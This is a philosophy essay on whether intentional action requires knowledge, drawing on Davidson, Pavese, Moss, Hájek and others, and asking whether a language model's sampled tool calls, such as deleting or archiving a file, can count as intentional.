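The philosopher Donald Davidson describes a man who presses hard as he writes on a stack of sheets with carbon paper between them, in order to make ten legible copies. The man doesn't know that he is succeeding, or even believe it with any confidence. But Davidson says that if he is in fact making ten legible copies, he is certainly doing so intentionally. Shepherd and Carter (2022), in *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action*, note that this case has persuaded a number of philosophers that intentional action does not require knowledge.

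The copier at least knows that he is writing and pressing hard. Davidson accepted that an agent must know what he is doing under some description, and one could try to replace premise 5 with this weaker requirement.

Kieran Setiya's example of Mary is harder to deal with in this way. Mary's arm was paralysed for some time. It has healed, but she does not fully believe this. She tries to clench her fist, and it closes. Setiya thinks she clenches it intentionally, although she did not believe that she could. Pavese (2020) explains in *Probabilistic Knowledge in Action* that clenching a fist can be a basic action, one that a person does not do by doing something else. The copier makes copies by pressing hard, and he knows that he is pressing. Mary may know that she is trying, but she does not clench her fist by making a simpler movement that she could be sure of.

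### Success without knowledge

A defender of Anscombe can argue that the copier is lucky if he succeeds in making ten copies, and so does not make them intentionally. Michael Thompson compares the copier's writing to buying a lottery ticket, and Will Small compares the copier to a slow, untrained runner attempting a four-minute mile.

Shepherd and Carter answer with a case in which success comes from skill. In 2003 the baseball player Albert Pujols got a base hit in 35.9% of his official attempts, compared with 26.3% for the average player. Suppose he intends to get a hit, believes as he swings that he is getting one, and does. Years of practice explain the hit, so he is not like a lottery winner. But if he had believed this at every attempt, he would have been wrong nearly two times in three, and a belief that unreliable is not knowledge. Shepherd and Carter conclude that we allow much more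 failure in similar circumstances when we call an action intentional than when we call a belief knowledge. For an ability to produce knowledge, the beliefs it forms would have to be right about 90% of the time. They also give everyday examples, such as cracking an egg without spilling any down the side of the bowl.

Professional golfers sink an eight-foot putt only a little over half the time, but it would be odd to say that they never do it on purpose. Putting may be better evidence than batting, because no opponent interferes with the putt. Kirley (2022), in *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success*, points out that a batter's success depends on what his opponents do, which he generally can't know in advance, so his choice of swing may be partly a guess.

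In *Essentially Intentional Action*, Baron-Schmitt and Schultheis give an example that involves no special skill. A woman whose house has run out of water goes out in the dark to use the pump. Her landlord, who often lies, has truthfully told her that it works. She is refilling the water supply intentionally, but she doesn't know that she is refilling it, because she doesn't know that the pump works.

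Another objection does not depend on intuitions about hard cases. Juan Piñeros Glasscock imagines Sisyphus mopping a floor from noon to midnight with water that slowly gets filthier. At noon he is intentionally cleaning the floor, but by midnight he is only making it dirtier. Suppose that whenever he is intentionally cleaning the floor, he knows that he is. Suppose also that knowledge needs a margin for error, so that whatever he knows at one moment must still be true a moment later, when almost nothing has changed. Then he is still intentionally cleaning the floor a moment after noon, and he knows that he is. Repeating this reasoning for each later moment implies that he is still intentionally cleaning the floor at midnight, which is false.

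Pavese and Bob Beddor avoid the contradiction by changing what Sisyphus has to know. In *Practical Knowledge First* (2022), Pavese explains that Sisyphus need only know that he is cleaning the floor, not that he is doing so intentionally. The chain then breaks at the second moment, because it follows that he is cleaning the floor but not that he is doing so intentionally. Baron-Schmitt and Schultheis reply that people can do some things, such as lying, only intentionally. For those acts the chain would not break.

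### Knowledge of an act in progress

Thompson and Small defend the knowledge requirement by pointing out that Anscombe's claim is about what a person *is doing*, not what she will have done. I can be driving to your house, and know it, even if my car breaks down and I never arrive.

Kirley applies this to two versions of the copier case. In one, he can check the stack, remove the good copies and press again until he has ten. He knows throughout that he is making ten copies, because a blank tenth sheet would show only that he hadn't finished. In the other, he has one attempt. Thompson and Small agree that he then doesn't know he is making ten copies, but they also deny that he makes them intentionally. Like the lottery player, he knows he will succeed only if what he is doing now happens to be enough.

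Kirley objects that this confuses surprising success with lucky success. If you name a number from one to six, roll a die, and win unless your number comes up, your chance of winning is five in six. Winning is no surprise, but it is still pure luck. A dancer who has mastered a difficult move may be so nervous that she badly overestimates her chance of a mistake. If she performs it correctly, her success surprises her, but she still does it intentionally.

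On Kirley's account, the dancer succeeds because she knows how to do the move, and she can know how without knowing that she knows how. A pianist who has not practised for years may wonder whether she still knows how to play the *Moonlight Sonata*, and find out by playing it. The copier with one attempt may similarly have the skill to make ten copies while doubting that he has it, whereas nobody has the skill to win a fair lottery.

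Kneer, in *Success and Knowledge in action*, wants to save the knowledge requirement but agrees that appealing to acts in progress is not enough. A swimmer who turns back after a few strokes was never crossing the Channel, and while someone is swimming, there may be no fact yet about whether she will get across. Kneer argues that once she has crossed, we can truly say she knew she was crossing, if she had a well-justified belief at the time. Her actual reliability can justify that belief, even if she has doubts. On this view, a copier who is in fact good at making ten copies might know that he is making them.

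This is a good answer for a skilled person who underrates himself, but it doesn't help with Pujols, who really is unreliable, or with the pump, where the problem is the landlord's word. So premise 5 is probably too strong as stated. Baron-Schmitt and Schultheis would replace it with the very weak condition that the agent has "some idea" that she is doing the thing. Pavese's more demanding proposal keeps the word "knowledge" but applies it to degrees of belief.

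### Moss on credences as knowledge

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Philosophers have traditionally held that only a full belief can be knowledge, and have judged credences by other standards, such as whether the evidence justifies them. Sarah Moss argued in her 2018 book *Probabilistic Knowledge* that a credence can be knowledge. Easwaran (2018), in a review of the book, gives the example of someone who knows that a restaurant is probably to the left, but not that it is to the left. That knowledge seems enough to make turning right irrational.

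We can know facts *about* probabilities, such as how often it snows in March, but Moss means something more radical, as MacFarlane (2019) explains in *On Probabilistic Knowledge*. For Moss, believing that snow is likely is having a high credence in snow, not believing something about frequencies, objective chances or evidence. She represents the content of this belief as the set of all probability functions that give snow a high probability. A person believes that snow is likely if her own credences are in that set.

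Knowledge must be true, but it is not obvious how a credence could be. It will either rain or not, so it is unclear what would make it true that rain is likely. According to Pavese, Moss's answer is that for it to be true that rain is likely is just for rain to be likely. Many philosophers also think that knowledge must be safe, meaning that the belief could not easily have been false. Moss treats safety in the same way, so my belief that rain is likely is safe if I would not easily have held it when rain was not likely.

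A credence can be well supported without being knowledge. Suppose 60% of the people at a rodeo climbed the fence to avoid paying. The organisers are justified in having a credence of 0.6 that Elwood, one of the spectators, climbed it. But Moss denies that they know he is 60% likely to have done so, because they can't rule out that he is an exception to the statistics.

MacFarlane raises a problem about truth for the view that credences can be knowledge. Suppose I toss a fair coin and do not look at it. If any credence is knowledge, my credence of 0.5 in heads should be. Then I look and know that it is certainly heads. If that is true, it is false that heads is 0.5 likely, so I now have to deny that my earlier credence was knowledge. MacFarlane would handle the change by making truth relative to the person assessing a claim, but Moss rejects that approach. Schimmelpfennig (2023), in *Probabilistic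 Truth, Relativism, and Objective Chance*, also tries to solve the problems that the requirement that knowledge be true creates for Moss.

### Likely enough to succeed

Pavese uses Moss's idea to defend a connection between action and knowledge. Mary doubts that her arm works, but she has some credence that her fist will close, or she would have no reason to try. If that credence can be knowledge, her case no longer shows that a person can act intentionally without knowing anything relevant. Pavese's condition is that if someone succeeds in doing something intentionally, she knows of some means that she is sufficiently likely to succeed by using it. Roughly, she must know that

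$$P(\text{result} \mid \text{means}) \geq \theta,$$

where the threshold $\theta$ varies with the task. The copier's means is pressing hard. For a basic action like Mary's, the means is not another action but her intention to clench her fist. The threshold can be very low, since Pavese allows that a batter who fails 19 times in 20 may still hit the ball intentionally the one time he succeeds.

Shepherd and Carter reply with the example of two basketball players. Ticha has a 50% chance of making a shot but thinks it is about 25%. Marcus makes around 35% of his shots but is sure that every one is going in. Both sometimes score intentionally, despite having false beliefs about their chances.

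Pavese has a reasonable answer to the first case. If a 20% chance is enough for this kind of shot, then Ticha's credence of 0.25 is high enough for her to count as believing that she is sufficiently likely to score, and that belief is true even though 25% is the wrong figure. Marcus's case is harder because, although his credence is also high enough, he would have it even if he were throwing from the car park, so it is hard to call it knowledge. His case suggests that skill and intention can be enough even when the agent's opinion of his chances is worthless.

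Pavese ends with a different worry. Part of the reason for connecting knowledge with intentional action was to explain why people succeed, not just why they try. Suppose Cindy buys a ticket in a fair lottery, wrongly believing that someone has rigged it for her, and wins. She does not win intentionally, and Pavese's explanation is that she did not know the ticket would win. But if someone knows only that she is likely to succeed, her knowledge may explain only why success was *likely*. Pavese leaves open whether it can also explain the success itself.

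### Odds of success and odds over acts

In the example of the model that has to free disk space, suppose a single draw selects the tool call, with a probability of 0.7 for deleting a file and 0.3 for archiving it. Suppose too that the network's credences match these odds, although tests of what models can report give only limited support for that.

On Moss's account, the credence of 0.7 in deletion could be knowledge. It is true if deletion is 0.7 likely, but whether it is safe depends on the sampler. With the same scores, deletion is 70% likely at temperature 1, 84% likely at 0.5 and 60% likely at 2, and the network cannot detect the setting. If a developer could easily have chosen 0.5 or 2, the credence is not safe, because the network could easily have held it when the real odds were different. The network could still know that deletion is more likely than not, because that holds at every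 temperature. If the service fixes the temperature at 1, the exact figure may be safe as well.

So Moss's account could extend to a model's knowledge of its odds. But these are not the odds in Pavese's condition. The copier is already pressing hard in order to make ten copies, and doubts only whether it will work. The model's 0.7 is the chance that it will delete the file at all. If $G$ is a goal and $a$ stands for each act the agent might do, the chance of reaching the goal is

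$$P(G) = \sum_a P(a)\, P(G \mid a).$$

For the copier, $P(a)$ is 1 for pressing hard, and all the doubt is in $P(G \mid a)$. For the model, suppose that deleting the file would free enough space 99% of the time and archiving it would do so 90% of the time. Then the chance of freeing enough space is

$$0.7 \times 0.99 + 0.3 \times 0.90 = 0.963.$$

Pavese's condition is about $P(G \mid a)$, whereas the model's output distribution gives $P(a)$.

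The model might meet Pavese's condition for freeing disk space, since either call will probably work and the network may have learned this in training. It is much less clear that the model could meet the condition for deleting the file in particular, because that would require some means by which it was trying to delete the file. If it had formed an intention to delete the file, and 0.3 was the chance that the sampler would pick the other call instead, it would be rather like Mary. But if both calls are acceptable ways to free space, the network is merely giving one call more probability than the other, not trying to delete the file and risking failure.

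The difference is clearest when the less likely outcome occurs. If the tenth sheet is blank, the copier has failed at what he was trying to do, and so has Mary if her hand stays open. But if a model archives the file, it has freed the space in another way, starting from exactly the same state, rather than tried and failed to delete it.

Kirley describes a chess player, Peter, who remembers that one of two procedures will force checkmate but not which. He picks one arbitrarily and wins. Kirley says Peter did not checkmate his opponent intentionally, because he was lucky to pick the right procedure. But Peter knew which procedure he was following and was unsure only whether it would work. The model, by contrast, may be confident that either call will work, but it can't know which one it will make until the draw.

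Pavese's low threshold does not help. If a 5% chance is enough for a batter, the network may know both that it is likely enough to delete the file and that it is likely enough to archive it. Baron-Schmitt and Schultheis's condition has the same problem, since the network could have some idea that it will delete the file and some idea that it will archive it. Knowledge that the network has equally about both acts beforehand cannot be what makes either one intentional. Pavese could fairly reply that the condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the agent also needs an intention.

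Pavese's 2022 paper makes this part of what the agent must know, since it requires a person who does something intentionally to know that she is doing one thing *in order to* do another. The doubting copier meets this requirement, because he knows that he is pressing hard in order to make ten copies. But if the network has no aim of deleting rather than archiving, it is not doing anything in order to delete, and so it cannot know that it is. Pavese also considers a weaker requirement for people who act without thinking, such as someone driving home out of habit. They need only be in a position to know what they are doing, meaning that if they believed they were doing it, that belief would be knowledge. A network that formed the belief "I am deleting the file" before the draw would be right only if the sampler happened to select deletion.

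The worry about explanation is also more serious for the model than for the copier. When the copier succeeds, we can explain his success by adding that he pressed hard enough. As in the luck objection, the model's 0.7 probability of deletion explains why most runs end in deletion but not why this one did, and we could add only the sampler's random number.

If the sampler uses a pseudorandom generator, the seed determines the number before the network has finished computing, so the network is like someone who has tossed MacFarlane's coin but not looked. Once the token comes back, it is certain that the model has chosen deletion. On MacFarlane's reasoning, the network would then have to deny that it had known deletion was 0.7 likely, whereas the teacher who writes "Thursday" on the board does not have to take back what she knew when she started.

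The comparison with the copier works better when the user has told the model to delete the file and the network's state clearly favours deleting it. Archiving the file would then be a mistake, like writing "Tuesday" on the board, and the model would have a 0.3 chance of making it. If premise 5 is too strong for the copier, it is too strong for this model as well.

### The lottery problem

A forecast that is right 70% of the time does not normally count as knowledge. When a network gives one token a probability of 0.99, it may seem to know what it will do. It matters whether this is knowledge, because at least half of the tokens in the chat replies that G. and Lindsey measured were about that predictable.

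The standard test is a fair lottery. You hold one ticket out of a million, so your credence that it will lose should be 0.999999. Most philosophers still deny that you know it will lose. If you knew that about your ticket, you could know it about every other ticket too, and conclude that no ticket will win, which is false. On Moss's view, you can know that your ticket is very unlikely to win, but this is different from knowing that it will lose. Yet we say that people know where their parked cars are, although thieves take far more than one car in a million. So high probability alone does not seem to make a belief knowledge.

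Safety might explain the difference. In MacFarlane's strict form, a belief is safe only if there is no close possibility in which it is false. Your ticket would have won if the balls had bounced slightly differently, however many tickets there are. The theft of your car would usually take a bigger change. Shepherd and Carter use Duncan Pritchard's looser form, in which the belief need only be true in *most* close possibilities. The belief that your ticket will lose seems to pass that test easily. *Inductive Knowledge And Lotteries* (2020) argues that this is a deeper problem than defenders of safety have recognised. They have to rule out knowledge about lottery tickets without also ruling out obvious cases of knowledge based on past experience.

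Sampling a token is like drawing a lottery ticket. If deletion has a probability of 0.99, a random number of 0.400 selects deletion and 0.995 selects archiving, and the sampler is as likely to produce one number as the other. By the strict standard, neither a network at 0.99 nor one at 0.7 knows that it will delete the file, and a higher probability below 1 would not help. Removing archiving as an option, for instance with a top-p of 0.95, would make the network's belief safe.

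By the looser standard, a 0.99 probability of deleting the file is probably enough for the model to know that it will, and 0.7 may not be. But in a thousand runs at 0.99, the model will archive the file about ten times. The network is in the same state before every draw, so the model would have to know that it was going to delete the file only in the runs where it did, without any difference inside the network. Kneer could accept this, because on his view we can credit people with knowledge in retrospect. Still, we don't normally say after a lottery that everyone who lost had known they would, so even in retrospect, a true belief and excellent odds are not always enough for knowledge.

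Suppose that 0.99 does count as knowledge of what will happen. It still might not make the act intentional. Kirley adds that a person is not normally in a position to *lose* a lottery intentionally, although almost everyone who enters does lose. The verdicts in these cases do not follow the odds:

| Result | Chance | Verdict | Whose verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A batter who fails 19 times in 20 hits the ball | 0.05 | Can be intentional | Pavese |
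| Pujols gets a base hit | 0.36 | Often intentional | Shepherd and Carter |
| A player calls a fair coin toss correctly | 0.5 | Luck | Kirley |
| A player wins the game with the die | 0.83 | Luck | Kirley |
| One ticket in a million loses | 0.999999 | Not normally intentional | Kirley |

In the first two cases, the person is trying to get the result, and skill helps to produce it. In the others, nothing the person does makes the result more likely than chance. A probability of 0.99 can therefore come from something quite different than a probability of 0.7 does, but we can't tell this from the higher number alone.

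Suppose a model has reasoned its way to deleting the file, and would correct the call if the sampler picked the wrong one. The remaining 1% is then a risk in carrying out a plan, like the risk that the teacher's chalk will snap. Even if the network does not strictly know that it will delete the file, its position is close to that of the doubting copier, and uncertainty alone would not make the deletion unintentional.

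Suppose a user asks a model to check one invoice in a hundred, chosen at random, and the network gives "check" a probability of 0.01 each time. The model can be 99% sure that it will skip the next invoice, but checking it would not be a mistake, because the user asked for occasional checks. The model may be carrying out a random audit intentionally, and knowing the odds is part of doing that properly, even though sampling determines which invoices it checks.

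## Predicting an act and deciding on it

Suppose a model could report the exact odds of its next action, such as 70% for deleting a file and 30% for archiving it. An engineer could get the same figures by reading the scores off the network. In Anscombe's terms, the figures are an estimate because they rest on what is likely, whereas an intention rests on reasons for acting. If that is right, making the odds more accurate would still leave the model knowing its acts only as a well-informed spectator does. Philosophers have argued about how predicting one's own act fits with deciding on it, mostly in the case of people.

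### The marathon

In *Agency and Evidence*, Marušić and Schwenkler ask you to imagine that you are thinking of running a marathon. You have an 80% chance of getting a starting place in a lottery. If you get one and nothing outside you interferes, the chance that you will run is also 80%, because the training is hard and people give up. A bookmaker would offer the same odds on your getting a place as on your running once you have one.

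Marušić and Schwenkler argue that you can't treat the two figures in the same way. You can sensibly decide to run *if* you get a place, because getting one is not up to you. But it makes no sense to decide to run on condition that you run, since running is up to you. If you use the second figure as a forecast anyway, you end up thinking "I will run the marathon, though there is a 20% chance that I won't", which they consider incoherent.

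They also compare two things that might keep you from the race, an injured ankle and a wish to stay in bed. You can decide to run unless you are injured, because an injury would give you a reason not to run. Merely wanting to stay in bed gives you no such reason, so if you say "I'll run unless I don't feel like it", you have not yet decided to run.

A pundit who concludes that a politician will enter a race needs good evidence, because the politician's decision does not depend on what the pundit concludes. But whether you run the marathon does depend on what you conclude, so on this view, you can reasonably believe that you will run it without evidence that makes it likely enough. The difficulty still matters, but as a reason to join a training group, say, rather than as grounds for a prediction.

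Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, considers a runner with worse odds, who has kept only 30% of her past exercise resolutions. If the runner believes her record, it is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to run, and if she ignores it, she seems irrational. The same problem arises for people who marry or try to give up smoking. Vavova accepts that a person can bet against herself as a bookmaker would, but says that someone who does this treats something that is up to her as if it were not, and may cause her own failure.

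People say things like "I'll be there at six, though knowing me I'll be late." One explanation is that an intention is not a belief, so the two halves don't contradict each other. Marušić and Schwenkler reply that a person's intentions and beliefs must still fit together. The man making carbon copies seems to be a counterexample, because he intends to make ten and doubts that he will. But he doubts that the marks will reach the bottom sheet, which makes his case more like the lottery than the training. Their claim is more convincing when people doubt their own resolve. Someone who says "I'm going to run it, but I'll probably give up" sounds as if she has not made up her mind.

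### Deciding without knowing

Someone who decides to do something doesn't always know that she will do it. Marušić and Schwenkler compare deciding to doing a long calculation by hand. If you make no mistakes, you know the answer from the calculation alone. But if you then learn that you often make mistakes in such calculations, you no longer know the answer, even though you made none this time. Philosophers call such evidence a defeater. In the same way, a 20% chance of giving up defeats your knowledge that you will run, although your decision may be perfectly rational. If good reasons always had to produce knowledge, nobody could have a good reason to attempt anything very difficult.

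The same would apply to a model that has decided to delete a file if, according to its logs, it carries out only four in five of its plans. It might be right to keep to the plan, but it would not know that it was going to delete the file. On this account, practical knowledge does not come from good odds of following through, although bad odds can take it away.

### Bets on one's own choice

Decision theorists have argued about the narrower question of whether someone choosing between options can have a credence about which one she will take. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that she cannot. Isaac Levi defended a similar view under the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". Hájek argues against both in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016).

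Spohn's first argument is about betting. On a common definition, your credence in rain is 0.7 if you would pay up to 70 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it rains. Now suppose you are choosing between red and white wine, and white is worth two dollars more to you. Someone offers you one of these bets that you will order red:

| Price of the bet | Payout if you order red | Price divided by payout | Net gain | What you do |
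|---|---|---|---|---|
| $9 | $10 | 0.9 | $1 | Refuse and order white |
| $27 | $30 | 0.9 | $3 | Accept and order red |

The odds are the same, but you refuse one bet and accept the other. Since you can win either bet by ordering red, your choice depends only on whether the gain exceeds the two dollars you lose by giving up the white. Your willingness to bet therefore doesn't show how likely you thought you were to order red.

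Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, gives a different version. Suppose you prefer option $a$ to option $b$, and a bet with price $P$ pays $S$ if you choose $a$. Choosing $a$ together with the bet is worth

$$U(a) + S - P,$$

which is more than $U(a)$ whenever $P$ is less than $S$. You should therefore pay anything up to the full payout, so your betting rate for $a$ is 1. If betting rates are credences, you are already certain that you will choose $a$. Then $b$ is no longer a possibility for you, and a theory of rational choice has nothing left to rule out.

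Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, and Hájek both reject the inference from betting rates to credences. Hájek is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if falling asleep would win him a million dollars, he would probably lie awake worrying. The bet would change the credence it is meant to measure, but this does not show that he had no credence before anyone offered him the bet.

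Rabinowicz also objects that you would not pay nearly the full payout for the bet if you doubted that you would go through with $a$. Levi answers that this doubt changes the case. Taking the bet and doing $a$ is a single option, and something is an option for you only if choosing it is enough to bring it about. If you doubt that choosing it is enough, you are predicting something outside your control, and Levi has no objection to credences about that. He grants that credences about your own options can be coherent, but he thinks they are useless.

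### Whether such credences do any work

The argument from uselessness is stronger than the one from betting. In standard decision theory, the expected value of an act is

$$EU(a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a)\, U(s, a),$$

where $s$ stands for the ways things might turn out. The probability of the act itself, $P(a)$, does not appear. You compare the acts and choose the best, however likely you were to choose it.

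Hájek points out that some theories do use $P(a)$. Richard Jeffrey's theory, for example, calculates $P(s \mid a)$ by dividing $P(s \text{ and } a)$ by $P(a)$. Levi counts this against Jeffrey's theory, and Hájek himself would rather treat conditional probabilities as basic, so this example does little to settle the disagreement.

Brian Skyrms's account of deliberation is a better one. It starts with credences over the options, raises the credence in any option that looks better than the current mixture, and then recalculates. Imagine a footballer taking a penalty against a goalkeeper who is very good at reading her. If her credence that she will kick left is $p$, she should expect the keeper to dive left with about the same probability. If she scores only when the keeper goes the wrong way, then

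$$EU(\text{left}) = 1 - p, \qquad EU(\text{right}) = p.$$

The more confident she is that she will kick left, the better it looks to kick right. The process comes to rest at $p = 0.5$. Frank Arntzenius calls such a resting point a mixed decision, a decision to do each act with a certain probability. Her credences about her own options are sometimes useful, because they are part of how she deliberates.

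In more ordinary cases, Hájek finds it obvious that people have such credences. While still deciding what to drink with dinner, he judges that he is more likely to have red wine than red wine followed by port, and that he is more likely to do either than to drink a shot of petrol.

*Levi on causal decision theory* (Joyce, 2002) argues that credences about one's own acts can help explain an action but not justify it. Joyce agrees with Levi that "I will probably do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning, but he holds that an agent's beliefs about her own decisions are self-fulfilling. As she comes to see one option as better, she becomes more confident that she will decide on it, and that confidence is evidence that she will. So she may ignore her track record while she deliberates. Once she is certain which option she will choose, she has usually decided.

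### Looking through the question

Liu and Price (2019) argue in *Heart of DARCness* that the slogan captures something true, but that this truth has little to do with bets. They draw on the philosopher Richard Moran's account of "transparency". If someone asks whether you believe that it is raining, you look out of the window rather than search your mind for a belief about rain. Similarly, you normally answer "What will you do?" by considering what to do.

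They illustrate this with a bed and breakfast. Each morning the owner asks a guest whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order it tomorrow. He answers the first question by making a decision and the second by making a forecast. After his forecasts have been wrong for a week, she sarcastically asks whether he will have toast and whether he expects to order toast *today*. The second question now repeats the first, because he can answer it only by deciding whether to have toast.

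Hájek finds it odd that onlookers can have credences about what an agent will choose while she cannot, since she has more evidence than they do, such as a slight inclination towards the red wine. Liu and Price agree that she has special access to what she will do, but say that she gets it by deciding. Until she has finished deciding, her earlier expectation is out of date, like the arrival time on an airport board whose flaps are still turning. Meanwhile, a phone in her pocket could keep predicting her choice. Whether she and the phone together count as an agent with credences about its own options depends on how one defines an agent. Liu and Price would not count the phone as part of the agent, because it doesn't share responsibility for what she decides.

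*Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2019) argues that much of the dispute is about words. The philosopher Frank Ramsey distinguished trying to discover whether something is true from having the power to make it true or false. Joyce calls a half-formed intention a belief, but Ramsey would not. Both agree that a person who is deciding does not have to follow the evidence about what she will do. This matters for the argument about sampling because it means that even a perfectly accurate credence would not replace a decision.

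Transparency also gives another way to understand the experiments in which Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own answers. If a model predicts the second letter of the country it would name by first working out which country to name, it answers a question about itself in the way Moran describes. But unlike the guest who orders toast by saying "I'll have toast", a model that predicts "o", for Togo, has not committed itself to naming Togo. If several countries were likely, it may name a different one when asked for a country.

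### Forecast and policy

An output distribution can be a forecast of the next token or a policy, a rule that determines how often the system produces each token. Which it is depends partly on training. In the first stage of training, the text already exists. If $q_i$ is how often token $i$ really follows a certain passage, the average surprise is

$$-\sum_i q_i \log p_i,$$

and it is lowest when every $p_i$ equals $q_i$. If people follow "The weather today was cold and" with "grey" 66.5% of the time, the network does best by giving "grey" 66.5%. This is a forecast, and it can be wrong.

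In reinforcement learning, the model produces the text and a scoring program rates it. If token $i$ earns a reward of $r_i$, the average reward is

$$\sum_i p_i r_i,$$

which is highest when all the probability is on the token with the highest reward. If "grey" scores 1, "overcast" 0.9 and "wet" 0.8, the old odds earn about 0.96 on average, and saying "grey" every time earns 1. Frequencies in other people's writing no longer matter. In practice, developers score whole replies and usually limit how far this training can move the network, so the odds often stay well short of certainty.

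Forecasting and following a policy overlap across the stages of training. After the first stage, developers commonly train the network to imitate example answers, which again rewards it for predicting existing text. A network that has only been through the first stage already follows a policy, in a minimal sense, when a sampler uses its forecasts to write a web page. It may represent the imagined writer's aims without having them, much as a detective might guess what is on a shopper's list.

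A chat model also predicts and decides in a single conversation. As it processes a user's message, it computes a distribution over the next token after every token. These distributions are forecasts of text the user has already written, so the system normally discards them. When the reply begins, the sampler starts to use the distributions, and they determine what the reply is likely to be. G. and Lindsey's chat model was far more certain about the tokens of its own replies than about web pages, as one would expect if it were deciding on its replies rather than guessing someone else's text.

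A policy can still be accurate as a forecast. At temperature 1 with no cut-off, "grey" has a 66.5% chance of coming next because the network assigned it that probability. If the network had assigned it 90%, that would have been correct too. A weather forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain can be wrong, because the announcement doesn't affect the weather.

This resembles Joyce's self-fulfilling beliefs, but Liu and Price's example of a coin shows why self-fulfilment is not enough for a decision. Each face of the coin carries a sentence saying that the toss came up that way. Whichever sentence lands on top is true because it landed there, but the coin has not decided anything.

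### States that resemble intentions

If an output distribution is not an intention, something else in the network might be. The philosopher Iwan Williams examines this possibility in the paper "Intention-like representations in language models?". According to the abstract on the PhilPeople profile page *Iwan Williams*, the paper checks two kinds of internal representation against five properties that philosophers have associated with intentions. It finds that some of the representations resemble intentions in many respects, perhaps surprisingly many, but differ from human intentions in important ways.

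In the AITEC Philosophy Podcast interview *Iwan Williams*, Williams distinguishes intentions from beliefs. A belief that there is beer in the fridge is supposed to match what is in the fridge, while an intention to put beer there is supposed to change it. To find an intention in a model, one would therefore look for a state that both represents what the model is about to do and guides it towards doing it. Williams thinks that intentions may be a cluster of features, some of which a model could have without the others, so the question of whether a model has intentions may not have a yes-or-no answer.

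When Maar and colleagues altered rhyme plans, the words leading up to the rhyme changed too, which is a good example of such guidance. They got a similar effect with answers to questions, such as "whale". The state seems to shape the preceding words to fit a particular word. An output distribution with a 70% probability of "delete" doesn't steer the rest of the network towards deletion in this way.

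Vera uses "intention" more broadly, for the model's whole internal state before sampling, which then "collapses" into text. But if that state could lead to either deleting or archiving, it is not an intention to do either. The usual way to classify internal states is to list what beliefs, desires and intentions each do and see which list a state fits. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that this method has problems even in its standard cases.

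Another approach is to infer what language models intend from their behaviour. The AI researcher Francis Rhys Ward does this using a formal definition of intention, based on an agent's reasons for its decision. In the disk example, one could rerun the model with plenty of free space. If it then left the files alone, that would suggest it had been removing them to free space. But it would not show that the model had meant to delete the file rather than archive it, since either would have freed space.

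### What the draw leaves open

The network gives deletion a probability of 70% and archiving 30%, and the draw determines which one happens. For Marušić and Schwenkler, a decision settles the question, so this distribution can't be a decision to delete the file. The draw is more like the lottery for marathon places than like the runner's resolve to run. However, the marathon's organisers set the lottery's odds, whereas the network's own computation sets the odds of the draw, so the odds may be up to the model even though the result is not. A runner who wins a place also still has to run the race, whereas a drawn token is already in the text.

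Levi could accept that the network has a credence of 0.7 in deletion. He objects to credences about one's options, and by his test deletion is not yet an option, because nothing in the network's state is enough to bring it about. It would become one if the network could put practically all the probability on "delete". But if the credence is allowed, the network is predicting something it has not chosen. Joyce should say much the same. On his account, an agent sees herself as free to do something only if she believes that deciding to do it will cause her to do it, and this network's computation ends at 0.7, well short of the certainty people usually have when they finish deciding.

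Liu and Price describe two imaginary creatures with built-in randomisers that come close to this case. Partial Dice Head tosses an internal coin to decide whether to go left or right, and can have a credence of 50% in each while the coin is in the air. Total Dice Head has no coin, so it unplugs its processor and tosses that instead. It can't think about anything until the processor is back in place. An ordinary language model is more like Total Dice Head, because its network has finished computing when the sampler draws. Liu and Price use Total Dice Head as a crude picture of how choosing might interrupt self-prediction in people. But a language model's sampler doesn't weigh reasons, so the pause while it draws isn't evidence that the model is deciding.

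Hájek and others who allow credences about one's options can treat the distribution as both a forecast and a policy. If red and white wine seem equally good and Hájek tosses a fair coin to choose, he should have a credence of 0.5 in choosing each. A network might likewise have made a mixed decision. But it would have decided on the mixture, and from that decision it could know only that it will delete or archive with those odds.

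There should also be some reason for the mixture. The footballer has a reason to kick left half the time, and a model has a reason to check one invoice in a hundred if a user asked it to. But nobody asked the model to delete files 70% of the time. That figure may be left over from training on text in which some people deleted files and others archived them. It would then be a policy only in the sense that it fixes how often each act occurs.

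The situation is different once a reasoning model has decided to delete the file and only a 1% risk of the wrong tool call remains. Marušić and Schwenkler don't say how small such a risk must be before the agent can know what it will do. But the model can reduce the risk by adding a check before the call runs, much as a runner who doubts her resolve can join a training group.
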